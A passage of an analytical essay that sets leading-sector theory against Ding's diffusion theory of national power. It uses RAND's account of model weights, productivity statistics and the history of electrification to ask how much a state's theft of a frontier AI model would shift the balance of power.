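# Technology diffusion, leading sectors and what a stolen AI model would do to national power

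## What the dispute is about and how national power is measured

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to wide and intensive use across firms and industries. Scholars of international relations study it because new technology has helped some countries overtake others, and they disagree about how. One school credits dominance of innovation in a few new, very fast-growing industries, called leading sectors. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding credits the spread of a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. Electricity is the usual example because it kept improving, most industries found a use for it, and its users made further inventions.

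The disagreement bears on a practical question in AI policy. Suppose a state steals the world's most capable AI model from the company that built it, but lacks the skills, institutions and computing power to use it widely. Whether the theft changes the balance of power depends on what the state has actually taken and on what counts as a change in national power. The second question is harder to answer.

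### What a thief gets

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents consists largely of numbers called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well on its training data. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how companies could protect weights and described them as the product of everything costly in training: computing power, data and improvements in method. Anyone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

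According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and inference compute to run the copy. The architecture, the structure that the model has before training begins, contains much less information than the weights. An engineer can memorize it, and a thief might infer it from the weights. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. RAND put its cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or less than seven dollars per million words. An intelligence agency with suitable chips could therefore use a stolen model soon after the theft, free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Serving millions of workers every day would be harder, because the cost and the number of chips needed grow with use.

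The thief has a copy of one model as it stood on one date. The theft does not bring chips, data centres, the staff who know how to train a successor, or the customers whose payments help finance it. The developer still has the model but has lost exclusive possession of it, and that loss matters less once a better model replaces the stolen one.

Theft by one state also differs from a public leak. A theft adds one holder of the weights, and the thief gains on every country that lacks them. A leak makes the weights available to anyone with suitable hardware, including the thief's other rivals, so relative gains depend on who can make the most of them. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern models from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024. RAND notes that nobody gains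 by guarding particular copies once a model is public. Secrecy can limit what the thief gains, because a government that wants to hide a theft will find it awkward to offer the model to every firm in the country.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, copies part of a model's ability without access to its weights. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that American security agencies have warned about this kind of copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

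### Where the two theories part

Leading-sector theory is the older view and still the conventional one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers have historically become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Typical leading sectors include steel, chemicals, motor vehicles and semiconductors. In this theory, the country that innovates first in new industries takes the profits, and its lead in those industries makes it the leading power.

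Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to diffusion theory, a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy better than its rivals do, and where the technology was invented matters much less. In *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) infers that no single country can monopolise a technology as general as AI, and that governments would do better to train large numbers of people to apply it than to concentrate on frontier research alone.

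Both camps agree that technology drives growth and that growth underlies power. They disagree about where the gains arise, and the answer affects what a theft would transfer. A theft would directly weaken the leader's advantage if that advantage came from being the only one to have an invention, but the leader would keep most of it if it came from thousands of firms having learned to use the invention. Even on leading-sector theory, the thief would not automatically rise, because a monopoly on innovation is a capacity to keep producing new things, and one stolen model is a single product of that capacity.

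Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that middle powers such as the European Union, India and Japan hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal doubts that they can count on this.

### Why slow differences in growth decide who leads

Productivity is output per unit of input. The simplest version, labour productivity, divides output by hours worked. It rises when workers get more machines, and it also rises when firms find better ways of using the machines they have. To separate the two, economists use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A common formula is

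Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and A is total factor productivity. Nobody observes A directly. Economists measure the rest and treat what is left over as growth in A.

Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a year, its capital by 3% and its hours worked by 1%, and α is one third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth (a third of 3) and labour for about 0.67 (two thirds of 1). The remaining 1.33 points are growth in total factor productivity. That figure includes the effects of new technology, better management and economies of scale, as well as measurement errors. This makes it a rough guide to technical progress, but it is the usual one, and much of the argument over past industrial revolutions depends on it.

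Small differences in growth compound. If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 2% a year and the other at 3%, the faster one is 10% larger after ten years, 34% larger after thirty and 63% larger after fifty. A country that starts at half its rival's size and grows at 3% against the rival's 2% needs about 71 years to draw level. This is why both theories deal with change over decades. They are meant to explain power transitions, in which a rival overtakes a leading country in economic, and later often military, strength.

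By the same arithmetic, a theft that permanently raised the thief's output by 2%, but only once, would equal roughly two years of a one-point advantage in growth. That is a large sum of money, but too little to close most gaps between great powers. A theft that raised the growth rate itself for decades could matter much more. A single copied product ordinarily would not do that, because it falls out of date. AI could be an exception if a model can help build its successors. Segal warns that self-improving systems could widen the gap between the AI powers and their followers until the followers can never catch up. Whether a thief could join such a process depends on what else the process requires, above all computing power.

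### Measuring the power of a whole country

Much research on power transitions has relied on the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines six indicators of population, economic strength and military strength. The index measures the size of a country's resources well but their sophistication badly. Lind (2024), an article on the present balance of power, notes, for example, that the index shows the Soviet Union passing the United States in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was falling behind technologically, and ranks India third in the world in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and Britain.

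Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, is the common alternative. It has a related weakness: a very large population living close to subsistence can produce a large total but have little to spare. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that such gross figures leave out the costs of feeding, policing and caring for the population, and that a state can use only what remains against other states. *The Topography of Geopolitics*, published by The Strategy Bridge, explains that Beckley's index multiplies GDP, which stands for size, by GDP per person, which stands for efficiency. The index builds on a suggestion by the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

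Suppose country A has 100 million people who each produce $50,000 a year, and country B has a billion people who each produce $5,000. Both have a GDP of $5 trillion, but A scores ten times as high as B on Beckley's index. If every person needs $3,000 a year for food, shelter and basic services, A spends $0.3 trillion on these and has $4.7 trillion left, while B spends $3 trillion and has $2 trillion left. A has more to spare, as Beckley's reasoning implies, but only about 2.4 times as much. The index ranks the two countries correctly here, but its ratios should not be read as ratios of usable wealth.

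Since GDP per person is GDP divided by population, the index equals GDP squared divided by population. With population fixed, a 2% rise in GDP raises the score by about 4%. Productivity gains across the economy thus count twice, so the index, if anything, overstates how much power a country would gain if it put a stolen model to wide use.

To test whether the index picks out the countries that historians regard as powerful, Lind took an accepted list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 and compared each one, decade by decade, with the leading state of its time.

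| Measure, as a share of the leading state's | Middle half of great powers | Median | Separates great powers from other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45% | 27% | Yes |
| GDP per person | 38–70% | 59% | No |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8–28% | 15% | Yes |

GDP per person fails on its own because many small countries are rich, and because Japan before the Second World War was a great power with a fairly low income per head. The other two measures do well. Lind acknowledges that the test treats scholars' judgement of who was a great power as the truth. It can therefore show that the index agrees with historians, but not that a country with a higher score wins a contest.

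By Lind's numbers, a challenger does not need parity with the leader to be dangerous. The typical great power had about a quarter of the leader's GDP, and the Soviet Union sustained the Cold War for decades with at most 44% of American GDP. Lind reckons that China is already a superpower and exceeds the Soviet peak on most measures. If China stole the model, it would already be a serious rival, so "moving the balance" would mean bringing it closer to overtaking the United States. Whether the theft would do that is an open question.

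### One component of power

A state can become much stronger in one field while its total score hardly changes. If a stolen model let a hostile intelligence service find twice as many exploitable flaws in foreign software, the state's cyber capability would grow, perhaps within weeks, but its GDP would stay the same. Conversely, a model that helped every office and factory produce 2% more would raise Beckley's index by 4% without improving the state's cyber capability.

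*Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, goes further and argues that a single total of national power makes little or no sense for practical policy. There is no common unit for adding diplomats to warships, and most resources convert poorly into one another, so any total rests on arbitrary weights. These weights vary widely in practice. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026), for example, includes a forecast of Beckley's formula in its power index and gives it 0.83% of the total. Kitchen also points to Nigeria, whose GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014 when statisticians revised their method. On Beckley's index, which squares GDP, that revision would have multiplied Nigeria's power by about 3.6.

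Kitchen recommends that analysts assess power domain by domain and ask what confers an advantage in each, which may be rank, the size of the gap or the distance from the technical frontier. This approach is useful for assessing the effect of a stolen model. In cyber operations, the victim still has the same model and can use it to find and repair flaws, so the thief's gain depends on whether the model helps attack or defence more. In an export market, the gap in price and quality may determine who has the advantage, and the thief's shortage of chips matters a great deal.

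Aggregate measures are still useful despite this objection. Kitchen grants that they give social scientists a baseline for theory, and Lind's results suggest that over long periods a crude total does track which countries mattered. They suit the question of who will lead in thirty years, and aggregate power is what leading-sector theory and diffusion theory try to explain. They are a poor guide to what a thief could do next year with a copy of the best model and a few thousand chips. A theft could give the thief a dangerous advantage in one domain while barely changing its aggregate power. If that advantage were large enough to decide a war or cripple a rival's economy, the thief's aggregate power would then rise too.

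## Power from dominating new industries

Leading-sector theory is meant to explain how a country comes to lead the world and why it later loses the lead. Economists supplied the part about growth and trade, and political scientists added the parts about navies, wars and world leadership.

### Why the profits are large and temporary

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that growth comes in bursts because innovations arrive in clusters. New firms expand quickly, and older firms that cannot match them shrink or close, a process he called creative destruction. Thompson (1990) points out in *Long waves, technological innovation, and relative decline* that Schumpeter's term "innovation" covered new goods, markets, sources of raw materials and ways of organising an industry, as well as new machines. Walt Rostow, an American economic historian, applied Schumpeter's ideas to particular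 industries and identified the years in which each one grew faster than industrial production as a whole.

In 1966 the economist Raymond Vernon explained why the profits from a new product begin in one country and later leave it. In his "product cycle", firms first make a new product close to rich customers, because they often need to change the design and early buyers care little about price. Exports follow as foreign demand grows. Once the design settles, cost matters more, and factories abroad start making the product. Production finally moves to countries with low wages, and the country that invented the product may then import it.

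The political scientist Robert Gilpin applied this idea to national power. In 1975 he warned that American companies were speeding up the spread of American technology to future competitors by building factories abroad. His concern resembles today's concern about stolen AI models, although the companies were moving the technology legally and for profit.

### From a new industry to world leadership

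Modelski and Thompson (1996), in *Leading Sectors and World Powers*, connect these economic ideas to the history of war. They trace a sequence of leading countries from tenth-century China to the present-day United States. They argue that surges of innovation, which are tied to great wars, determine which country leads, and that each leader has two surges with a long period of war between them. Thompson (2012), in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, gives the dates below for the industrial era.

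| Leading country | Leading sectors | Years of fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cotton, iron | 1763–1792 |
| Britain | Railways, steam | 1815–1850 |
| United States | Steel, chemicals, electrical industry | 1873–1914 |
| United States | Motor vehicles, aviation, electronics | 1945–1973 |
| United States (Thompson adds a question mark) | Information industries | 2000–2030 |

The process begins with a radical innovation that several firms in one country develop at about the same time. For a while they have little foreign competition. American car makers are an extreme case. According to Thompson, the United States built at least 95% of the world's motor vehicles by 1914, and its share stayed above half until 1958. Firms in this position can charge well above cost at home and abroad.

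The new industries then raise the growth of the whole economy, and their effect can be large even while they are small. Suppose they make up 5% of output and grow by 20% a year, while the other 95% grows by 1%. The new industries add 1 percentage point to national growth and everything else adds 0.95, so a twentieth of the economy accounts for just over half the growth. A limit of the theory is that raising the growth of the other 95% from 1% to 2% would add nearly as much as the new industries do.

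Profits and tax revenue from the new industries pay for what Modelski and Thompson call global reach, the ability to send armed forces quickly over long distances. For most of the past five centuries, this required a navy. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* (Thompson, 2014) explains that pioneers needed sea power to protect their home base and the routes that carried their goods. The same gains later made leading countries a main source of credit for the rest of the world.

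Rasler and Thompson argue in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change* that the rise of a new economic leader unsettles relations among the strongest states, and that in the past a long war followed. Wealth and naval strength helped the new leader's coalition win. The leader then had a second surge of innovation while its exhausted allies and rivals rebuilt, and it used its position to shape the rules of trade and security. It eventually lost its advantage as others imitated its innovations.

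Even in this school, economic dominance is not enough for world leadership. Modelski (1995), in *The Evolution of Global Politics*, lists four qualifications: a lead economy, armed forces with global reach, an open society and responsiveness to the world's problems. A state that acquired the world's most profitable industry would still need the other three.

### Institutions, and why leaders grow rigid

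If power comes from innovating first, the institutions that produce breakthroughs matter most. Governments that accept this view fund research, compete for outstanding scientists and engineers, and favour an industry structure in which firms earn enough from one invention to pay for the next. Scholars disagree about how much the state should direct this work.

Drezner (2001), in *State structure, technological leadership and the maintenance of hegemony*, argues that centralised states are bad at fostering innovation, particularly at the technological frontier. A central government is more likely to choose the wrong policy, and no regional or local government can reverse the mistake. Drezner examined the rivalries between Britain and Germany in the late nineteenth century and between the United States and Japan in the late twentieth. In each case, the country he classes as more centralised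 (Britain in the first, Japan in the second) faltered after early success. He concludes that a state must be decentralised to stay at the frontier, which is a strong claim to base on two rivalries.

Herbert Kitschelt, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that the right institutions for an industry depend on its technology. Some technologies, such as nuclear power, have tightly connected parts, so a fault in one spreads to the others and the whole needs close central control. Software allows more independent work and requires much trial and error, which suits looser organisation. Because institutions change slowly, a country tends to do well in industries that fit its existing institutions and may struggle when the next important industries need different ones.

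Rasler and Thompson give several more reasons to expect leaders to fall behind. A pioneer has no competition at first and becomes complacent. Its old products still make money, so untried ones look like an unnecessary risk, and by the time the risk has fallen somebody else is ahead. Owners and workers in established industries also resist change. Boswell (1995), in *Hegemony and Bifurcation Points in World History*, describes two opposing forces. Growth in one industry pays for infrastructure and skills that help the next one, which favours the current leader. But the leader has also invested in older equipment and habits, which favours countries that missed the last surge. Boswell thinks the second force usually outweighs the first after two surges.

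*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) presents a formal model in which a leading country can fall behind without being complacent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a worker in the leading country earns $200 a day and makes 100 units with the old method, so labour costs $2 a unit. A new method yields only 80 units at first, or $2.50 a unit, so firms there sensibly keep the old one. In a poorer country, a less experienced worker earns $100 a day and makes only 40 units with the old method, also at $2.50 a unit. The new method yields 80 units there too, which cuts the cost to $1.25, so firms adopt it. If practice later makes the new method far more productive than the old one, these firms will already have years of experience with it that firms in the former leader lack.

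Scholars in this tradition disagree about how much the burdens of leadership contribute to a country's decline. Gilpin stressed the cost of protecting the world economy, which leaves less to invest, and the historian Paul Kennedy stressed commitments that outgrow a country's resources. Rasler and Thompson consider both secondary and argue that a country declines mainly because it stops leading in significant innovations, which makes its commitments too expensive. If they are right, losing any one technology matters less than losing the ability to produce the next.

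### How good the statistical evidence is

The central claim is that new industries drive the growth of the leading country. Rafael Reuveny and William Thompson tested it in a 2001 article, *Leading Sectors, Lead Economies, and Economic Growth*, and again in a 2004 book. Thompson reports that growth in the leader's leading sectors systematically drove its overall economic growth, and that both raised growth in the rest of the world. World growth in turn hurt the leader's new industries and slowed its national growth. Reuveny and Thompson take this as a sign that the leader suffers from its own success, because its innovations help others catch up.

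The result supports the theory, but some correlation between growth in leading sectors and national growth is automatic, because industries such as cars and steel are part of national output. A convincing test has to be based on either timing or effects outside the new industries.

Reuveny and Thompson (1999), in *Economic innovation, systemic leadership, and military preparations for war*, studied the timing of the link between leading sectors and military power. They applied vector autoregression, which relates each variable to its own past values and those of the others, to American data on innovation in leading sectors, the country's share of those sectors, its share of naval power, and its preparations for war. This method can show which changes tend to come first. In Thompson's summary of this line of work, growth in leading sectors leads to a larger share of them and to greater naval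 strength, and naval strength then helps the leading sectors. Causation in both directions fits the theory, but it makes it hard to say how much of a leader's power began with its technology.

The fullest published test is Reuveny and Thompson's *Uneven Economic Growth and the World Economy's North–South Stratification* (2008), which covers 1870 to 2000 and 56 countries with more than 90% of world output. Reuveny and Thompson treated Britain as the leader until 1914 and the United States afterwards. They averaged the growth rates of the leader's output in industries such as steel, chemicals, motor vehicles and semiconductors, and calculated its share of five major powers' combined output in those industries. They then estimated how these variables affected growth in two groups of other countries, divided by income per head. They counted a country as poor if its income per head was no more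 than a quarter of the world's highest.

| Change in the leading country | Effect on growth in other rich countries | Effect on growth in poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth of its leading sectors | 0.019 (0.012) | 0.006 (0.013) |
| Larger share of leading-sector output | −0.016 (0.021) | −0.047 (0.022) |
| Faster growth of its whole economy | 0.078 (0.053) | 0.098 (0.080) |
| Larger share of naval power | 0.052 (0.018) | 0.079 (0.023) |

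The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate. In the first row, when the leader's new industries grew 10 percentage points faster, other rich countries grew about 0.2 points faster and poor countries grew hardly any faster. Poor countries grew more slowly when the leader had a larger monopoly share.

Only the naval results are statistically strong. The estimate for leading-sector growth in rich countries is about 1.6 times its standard error. It is statistically significant at the lenient 10% level because Reuveny and Thompson used a one-tailed test, which counts effects only in the expected direction. It would narrowly fail the usual two-tailed test at that level. They also had to fill in 19% of the underlying data by drawing straight lines between known years.

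The pattern still supports Ding's side more than one might expect. The benefits of a new industry spread mainly to foreign countries that could absorb it. Reuveny and Thompson argue that poor countries benefited less because they lacked the skills, infrastructure, investment and know-how. A theory about monopoly therefore can't explain who catches up without a second theory about who can use a technology.

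Long waves of growth are the most disputed part of the argument. Modelski and Thompson believe that clusters of innovation produce waves of 40 to 60 years. The political scientist Joshua Goldstein tested for such waves in production data. By Thompson's count, the test got the direction wrong or missed it in 14 of 34 trials, and in 10 of 37 trials that allowed for a delay. Thompson conceded in 2014 that many economists do not believe the waves exist, and that those who do rarely agree on dates or causes. He would give up the waves if economists accepted that innovation is uneven. That seems reasonable, since monopoly profits and imitation do not have to follow a fifty-year cycle.

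### Which industries count

A more serious difficulty is that there is no agreed rule for identifying a leading sector. Rostow looked for sectors that grew faster than industry as a whole. Reuveny and Thompson say that leading sectors must have "made a difference" in their time, which is easier to judge once the winners are known. They also keep some industries in the index long after their fastest growth. Iron and steel stay in from 1800 to 1945, and motor vehicles from 1914 to 2000.

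Other choices are just as debatable. Thompson left aerospace out of his 1990 growth series because the figures for jet airframes fluctuated and distorted the average. Economic historians have argued for decades over how much railways contributed to growth. Boswell adds American silver to the list for the sixteenth century and, writing in 1995, gives the lead in information industries to Japan and the United States together. Observers of China now disagree in a similar way about which industries matter most. Some read its dominance of green technology as a sign that it will lead, while others think American strength in chip design matters more.

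A researcher who is free to choose the sectors can usually find one in which the eventual winner was ahead. Thompson's 1990 series matches the dates that Schumpeter and others had proposed, so his choices are not arbitrary, but the match would be more convincing if he had fixed the list of sectors in advance.

The indicators also blur the difference between the two theories. Reuveny and Thompson measure the electrical industry by electricity consumption, which reflects diffusion because it rises when factories and homes throughout the country use more power. They mention that other scholars call their leading sectors general-purpose technologies, but they treat the choice of name as unimportant. The choice matters for theft because a thief can copy an invention far more easily than the habits of everyone who uses it.

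### Thompson's revision: energy

Thompson revised the theory in 2012 to give energy a central place. He drew on the energy historian Vaclav Smil's observation that new engines, new fuels or both strongly influenced each long upswing in growth since the late eighteenth century. Stationary steam engines came first, then steam engines in trains and ships, then steam turbines and internal combustion engines, and after 1945 gas turbines. Britain led the move to coal and the United States the move to oil. Thompson suggests that this is why the industrial leaders outgrew earlier trading powers, which had relied on wind.

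Thompson also uses energy consumption to recognise a leader that has passed its peak. British energy consumption per person rose almost sixfold between 1800 and 1900, reached a high around 1910 and stayed flat until after the Second World War. American consumption per person rose by 47% between 1950 and 1975 and had levelled off by 1980. Thompson infers that each country had got most of what it could from its main fuel. He thinks the next leader will probably be the country that first moves to a new source of energy, and advises against looking only for "a new wave of gadgets".

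The evidence is limited because only two leaders have been through such a change, and Thompson acknowledges that information technology may not need one. But if he is right about energy, a copied model alone would help a thief even less, because the next leader would also need power stations.

### The theory in AI policy

Leading-sector reasoning is common in American policy on AI. IMF (2024), the review of Ding's book discussed earlier, connects the theory to the race between China and the United States. An influential early example is *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020) by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They warned that China had become a full-spectrum peer competitor in AI. Prominent measures in their comparison included research papers, patents and successful AI companies, which mostly show who is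 ahead in producing the technology.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which carries the slogan "Winning the Race", argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This argument follows leading-sector theory, but the plan also names slow adoption in large, established organisations as a bottleneck. Governments can hold both views at once, and their budgets and export controls show which one they weigh more heavily.

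### What the theory predicts about a leak

On this theory, a stolen model hurts the leader mainly by ending its monopoly profits early. Suppose a developer sells a billion units of AI service a year at $10 each, and each unit costs $2 to run. It earns $8 billion a year above running costs, from which it has to recover the cost of training. The thief paid nothing for training and can profit at any price above $2. If it has enough chips to serve the market, competition pushes the price towards $2 and most of the $8 billion goes to customers, with little left for the thief. A developer that expected three years without competition and got one would lose up to $16 billion in expected earnings.

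The leading country as a whole loses less than its developer does. If 60% of the customers live there, $4.8 billion of each year's lost profit stays in the country as lower prices, and the country loses the $3.2 billion that foreigners used to pay. The longer-term damage comes from lower investment, because a developer that earns less from this model has less to spend on the next one. Repeated theft is much more dangerous to a leader than a single theft, because if thefts became routine, investors would expect a short monopoly every time and might finance fewer large training runs.

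The leader can therefore decline relative to its rivals even if the thief never invents anything. Because the leader has slowed down, every other country moves closer to it, including those that had no part in the theft. A public leak should harm profits more than a theft by one state, since any firm with suitable chips could then sell the service.

The loss is large only if several conditions hold. Somebody has to sell the stolen model or something built on it, because an intelligence service that uses its copy in secret takes no customers from the developer. The seller needs a lot of inference compute. The theft also has to break a monopoly, but American developers already compete on price. Finally, the model has to stay valuable long enough for imitation to matter. If the developer releases a much better model six months later, the theft costs it at most six months of profit on the old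 one. Rasler and Thompson hold that technology spreads despite all efforts to keep it secret, so a theft brings forward a loss that would have happened anyway.

The prediction is at least testable. After a major theft, the victim's prices, export profits and research spending in that industry should fall sooner than they otherwise would have, whether or not the thief itself becomes more innovative.

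## Power from spreading a technology through the whole economy

Diffusion theory focuses on how a new technology benefits the innovator's customers, rather than on the innovator's profits. When electricity makes bakeries, shipyards and printing works more productive, most of the gain appears in those industries rather than in the power industry. Economists had studied general-purpose technologies for years before Ding applied the idea to national power, and their research explains why the gains usually come late.

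### Inventors and users depend on each other

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published what became the standard account of general-purpose technologies. They showed how three features of these technologies (continual improvement, wide use and further invention by users) reinforce one another. A smaller, cheaper chip gives a firm a reason to design a better hearing aid, and as more firms design products around chips, chip makers have more reason to improve them.

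A simplified version of their model shows what follows. Let z be the quality of the core technology and t the effort that each using industry puts into applying it, for example by redesigning products and retraining staff. The benefit in each industry is z × t, so effort pays better when the technology is good. Suppose that there are n industries, that effort costs each of them t²/2, that quality costs the inventor z³/3, and that the inventor and the users split the benefit equally. (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own model is more general. These functions keep the arithmetic short.)

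Each industry then does best by choosing t = z/2, and the inventor by choosing z so that z² = nt/2. Together these give z = n/4 and t = n/8. A single owner of the inventor and all the industries would keep the whole benefit and would choose z = n and t = n. With four industries, separate decisions lead to a quality of z = 1 and an effort of t = 0.5, while the single owner would choose 4 for both. Total benefit minus costs is about 1.2 with separate decisions and 10.7 with a single owner.

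The size of the gap depends on the functions, but its cause is general. Each side pays the full cost of its own investment and receives only part of the benefit, so it invests too little, which lowers the return on the other side's investment. Industries that never deal with each other also affect one another, so bakeries gain when shipyards electrify. If four more industries adopt the technology in the example, its quality doubles to 2, and each of the original four doubles its effort to 1 even if nothing else about its business has changed. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggested that a large, predictable buyer can help start this process, as the American military did for early semiconductors.

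The model allows a technology's inventor and users to live in different countries, as when American chips improved Japanese cameras. This is a problem for any theory of national power. Diffusion theory therefore has to explain why some countries apply a technology better than others that can also buy it, and Ding attributes the difference mainly to education and training.

### Why factories gained so late from electric motors

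Electric motors are the best-studied example of the delay. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how a typical American factory worked before it had them. One steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

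Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell power. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Some older plants kept this arrangement for decades, including a shoe factory in Maine that used it until 1962.

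During the 1890s some firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. A department could then shut down its motor when it had no work. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the direct saving was less than 1% of those costs.

The larger gains came when firms gave every machine its own motor. This usually cost more to install, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times that of a shared motor. But managers could now arrange the machines in the order of the work. With no shafts overhead, they could also use travelling cranes anywhere in the plant and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.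 Those reports probably came from the more successful conversions, but the gains were many times larger than any saving in coal.

According to Devine, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Devine also reproduces the economist John Kendrick's estimates of output, hours and capital in American manufacturing. Applying the earlier formula for total factor productivity to these estimates, with capital's share at one third, gives the following yearly growth rates.

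| American manufacturing | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Hours worked | 2.3% | −0.5% |
| Capital | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Total factor productivity | about 0.1% | about 5% |

Electricity overtook steam as the main source of factory power by 1920. Much of the changeover therefore took place in a decade when total factor productivity hardly grew. Productivity surged only afterwards, so installing electric motors was not enough on its own to produce the surge.

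David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to a new kind of factory built around electric power, which saved fixed capital while raising labour productivity in a wide range of operations. Electricity may not account for the whole surge, because the First World War distorted the earlier decade, and labour markets and management methods also changed in the 1920s. But the new management methods and the new factories suited each other, so their effects may not be separable.

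Paul David explained the delay in a well-known 1990 article that compared the electric dynamo with the computer. Owners of profitable steam-driven factories had little reason to scrap them, and redesign paid best when a firm was building a new factory anyway. This part of his explanation is somewhat encouraging for latecomers, because a country with few old factories has less to scrap and can copy layouts that others discovered by trial and error.

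### The investment that statistics miss

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later argued that the statistics are part of the problem. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on redesigning work, training staff and organising data. Statisticians count the wages but leave out most of what this work creates. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the result the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and later climbs above its starting point.

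Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and its measured labour and capital never change. For five years, firms divert 5 units' worth of work to reorganisation. Every unit invested adds 0.2 units to ordinary output in each later year.

| Year | Output given up for reorganisation | Gain from earlier reorganisation | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 96 |
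| 3 | 5 | 2 | 97 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 98 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 99 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 105 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% in the first year and rises by 6% in the last, although nobody invents anything in either year. The early figures are too low because they leave out part of what firms produced, and the later ones are too high because they leave out an input, the better organisation that firms had built up. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after correcting for such hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, American total factor productivity was about 16% above the official level at the end of 2017.

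This complicates comparisons of national power. Beckley's index depends on the square of GDP, so the country in the example would lose almost 10% of its score in the first year, while it was preparing to grow. The J-curve also makes it too easy to excuse a technology that never pays off. Such a technology produces the same dip, and for several years an observer who looks only at productivity cannot tell the two cases apart.

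### Technologies arrive sooner, but use differs more

The history of electrification covers only one technology in one country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 major technologies, from the spinning machinery of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries. Its aim was to separate how late a country adopts a technology from how intensively it eventually uses it.

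Comin and Mestieri compared curves of use over time, such as the number of telephone lines relative to GDP. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but they sit further to the right in countries that start later and lower in countries that use the technology less. They allowed for national income, since richer countries buy more of most things. The table gives their averages across countries for some of the technologies, with intensity converted from logarithms.

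| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay in adoption | Average intensity of use, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

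Delays have shrunk everywhere, and faster outside the West. The estimated trends imply that if one technology is invented a century after another, its delay is about 53% shorter in Western countries and 65% shorter elsewhere. But non-Western countries' intensity of use has fallen relative to the West's, and is about 39% lower for the later technology. The intensity trend fits the data loosely, as the uneven last column suggests, and the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries.

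Comin and Mestieri then put both trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries, a group that includes Japan, was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap grew by a factor of about 3.9. In the model it grows by a factor of 2.95, or about 75% of the actual increase. Delays account for half of the model's nineteenth-century divergence. In the twentieth century, shorter delays would have helped poor countries catch up, but the difference in intensity outweighed them. When Comin and Mestieri kept intensity at its pre-industrial level, the model's relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820.

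These results are good evidence that a technology's arrival in a country is distinct from how intensively it is used there, and that use matters more for income today. They are weaker evidence for Ding's theory. Comin and Mestieri compare rich countries with poor ones, while Ding compares great powers that were all fairly advanced. Comin and Mestieri also do not know why intensity diverged, and their measure reflects everything from bad roads to lobbying against a new technology. They looked briefly at whether general-purpose technologies account for the widening gap and found little sign of it, so intensive use seems to matter for many kinds of technology.

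### Ding's theory in three contrasts

Ding uses these ideas to explain power transitions. He contrasts diffusion theory with leading-sector theory on three points.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
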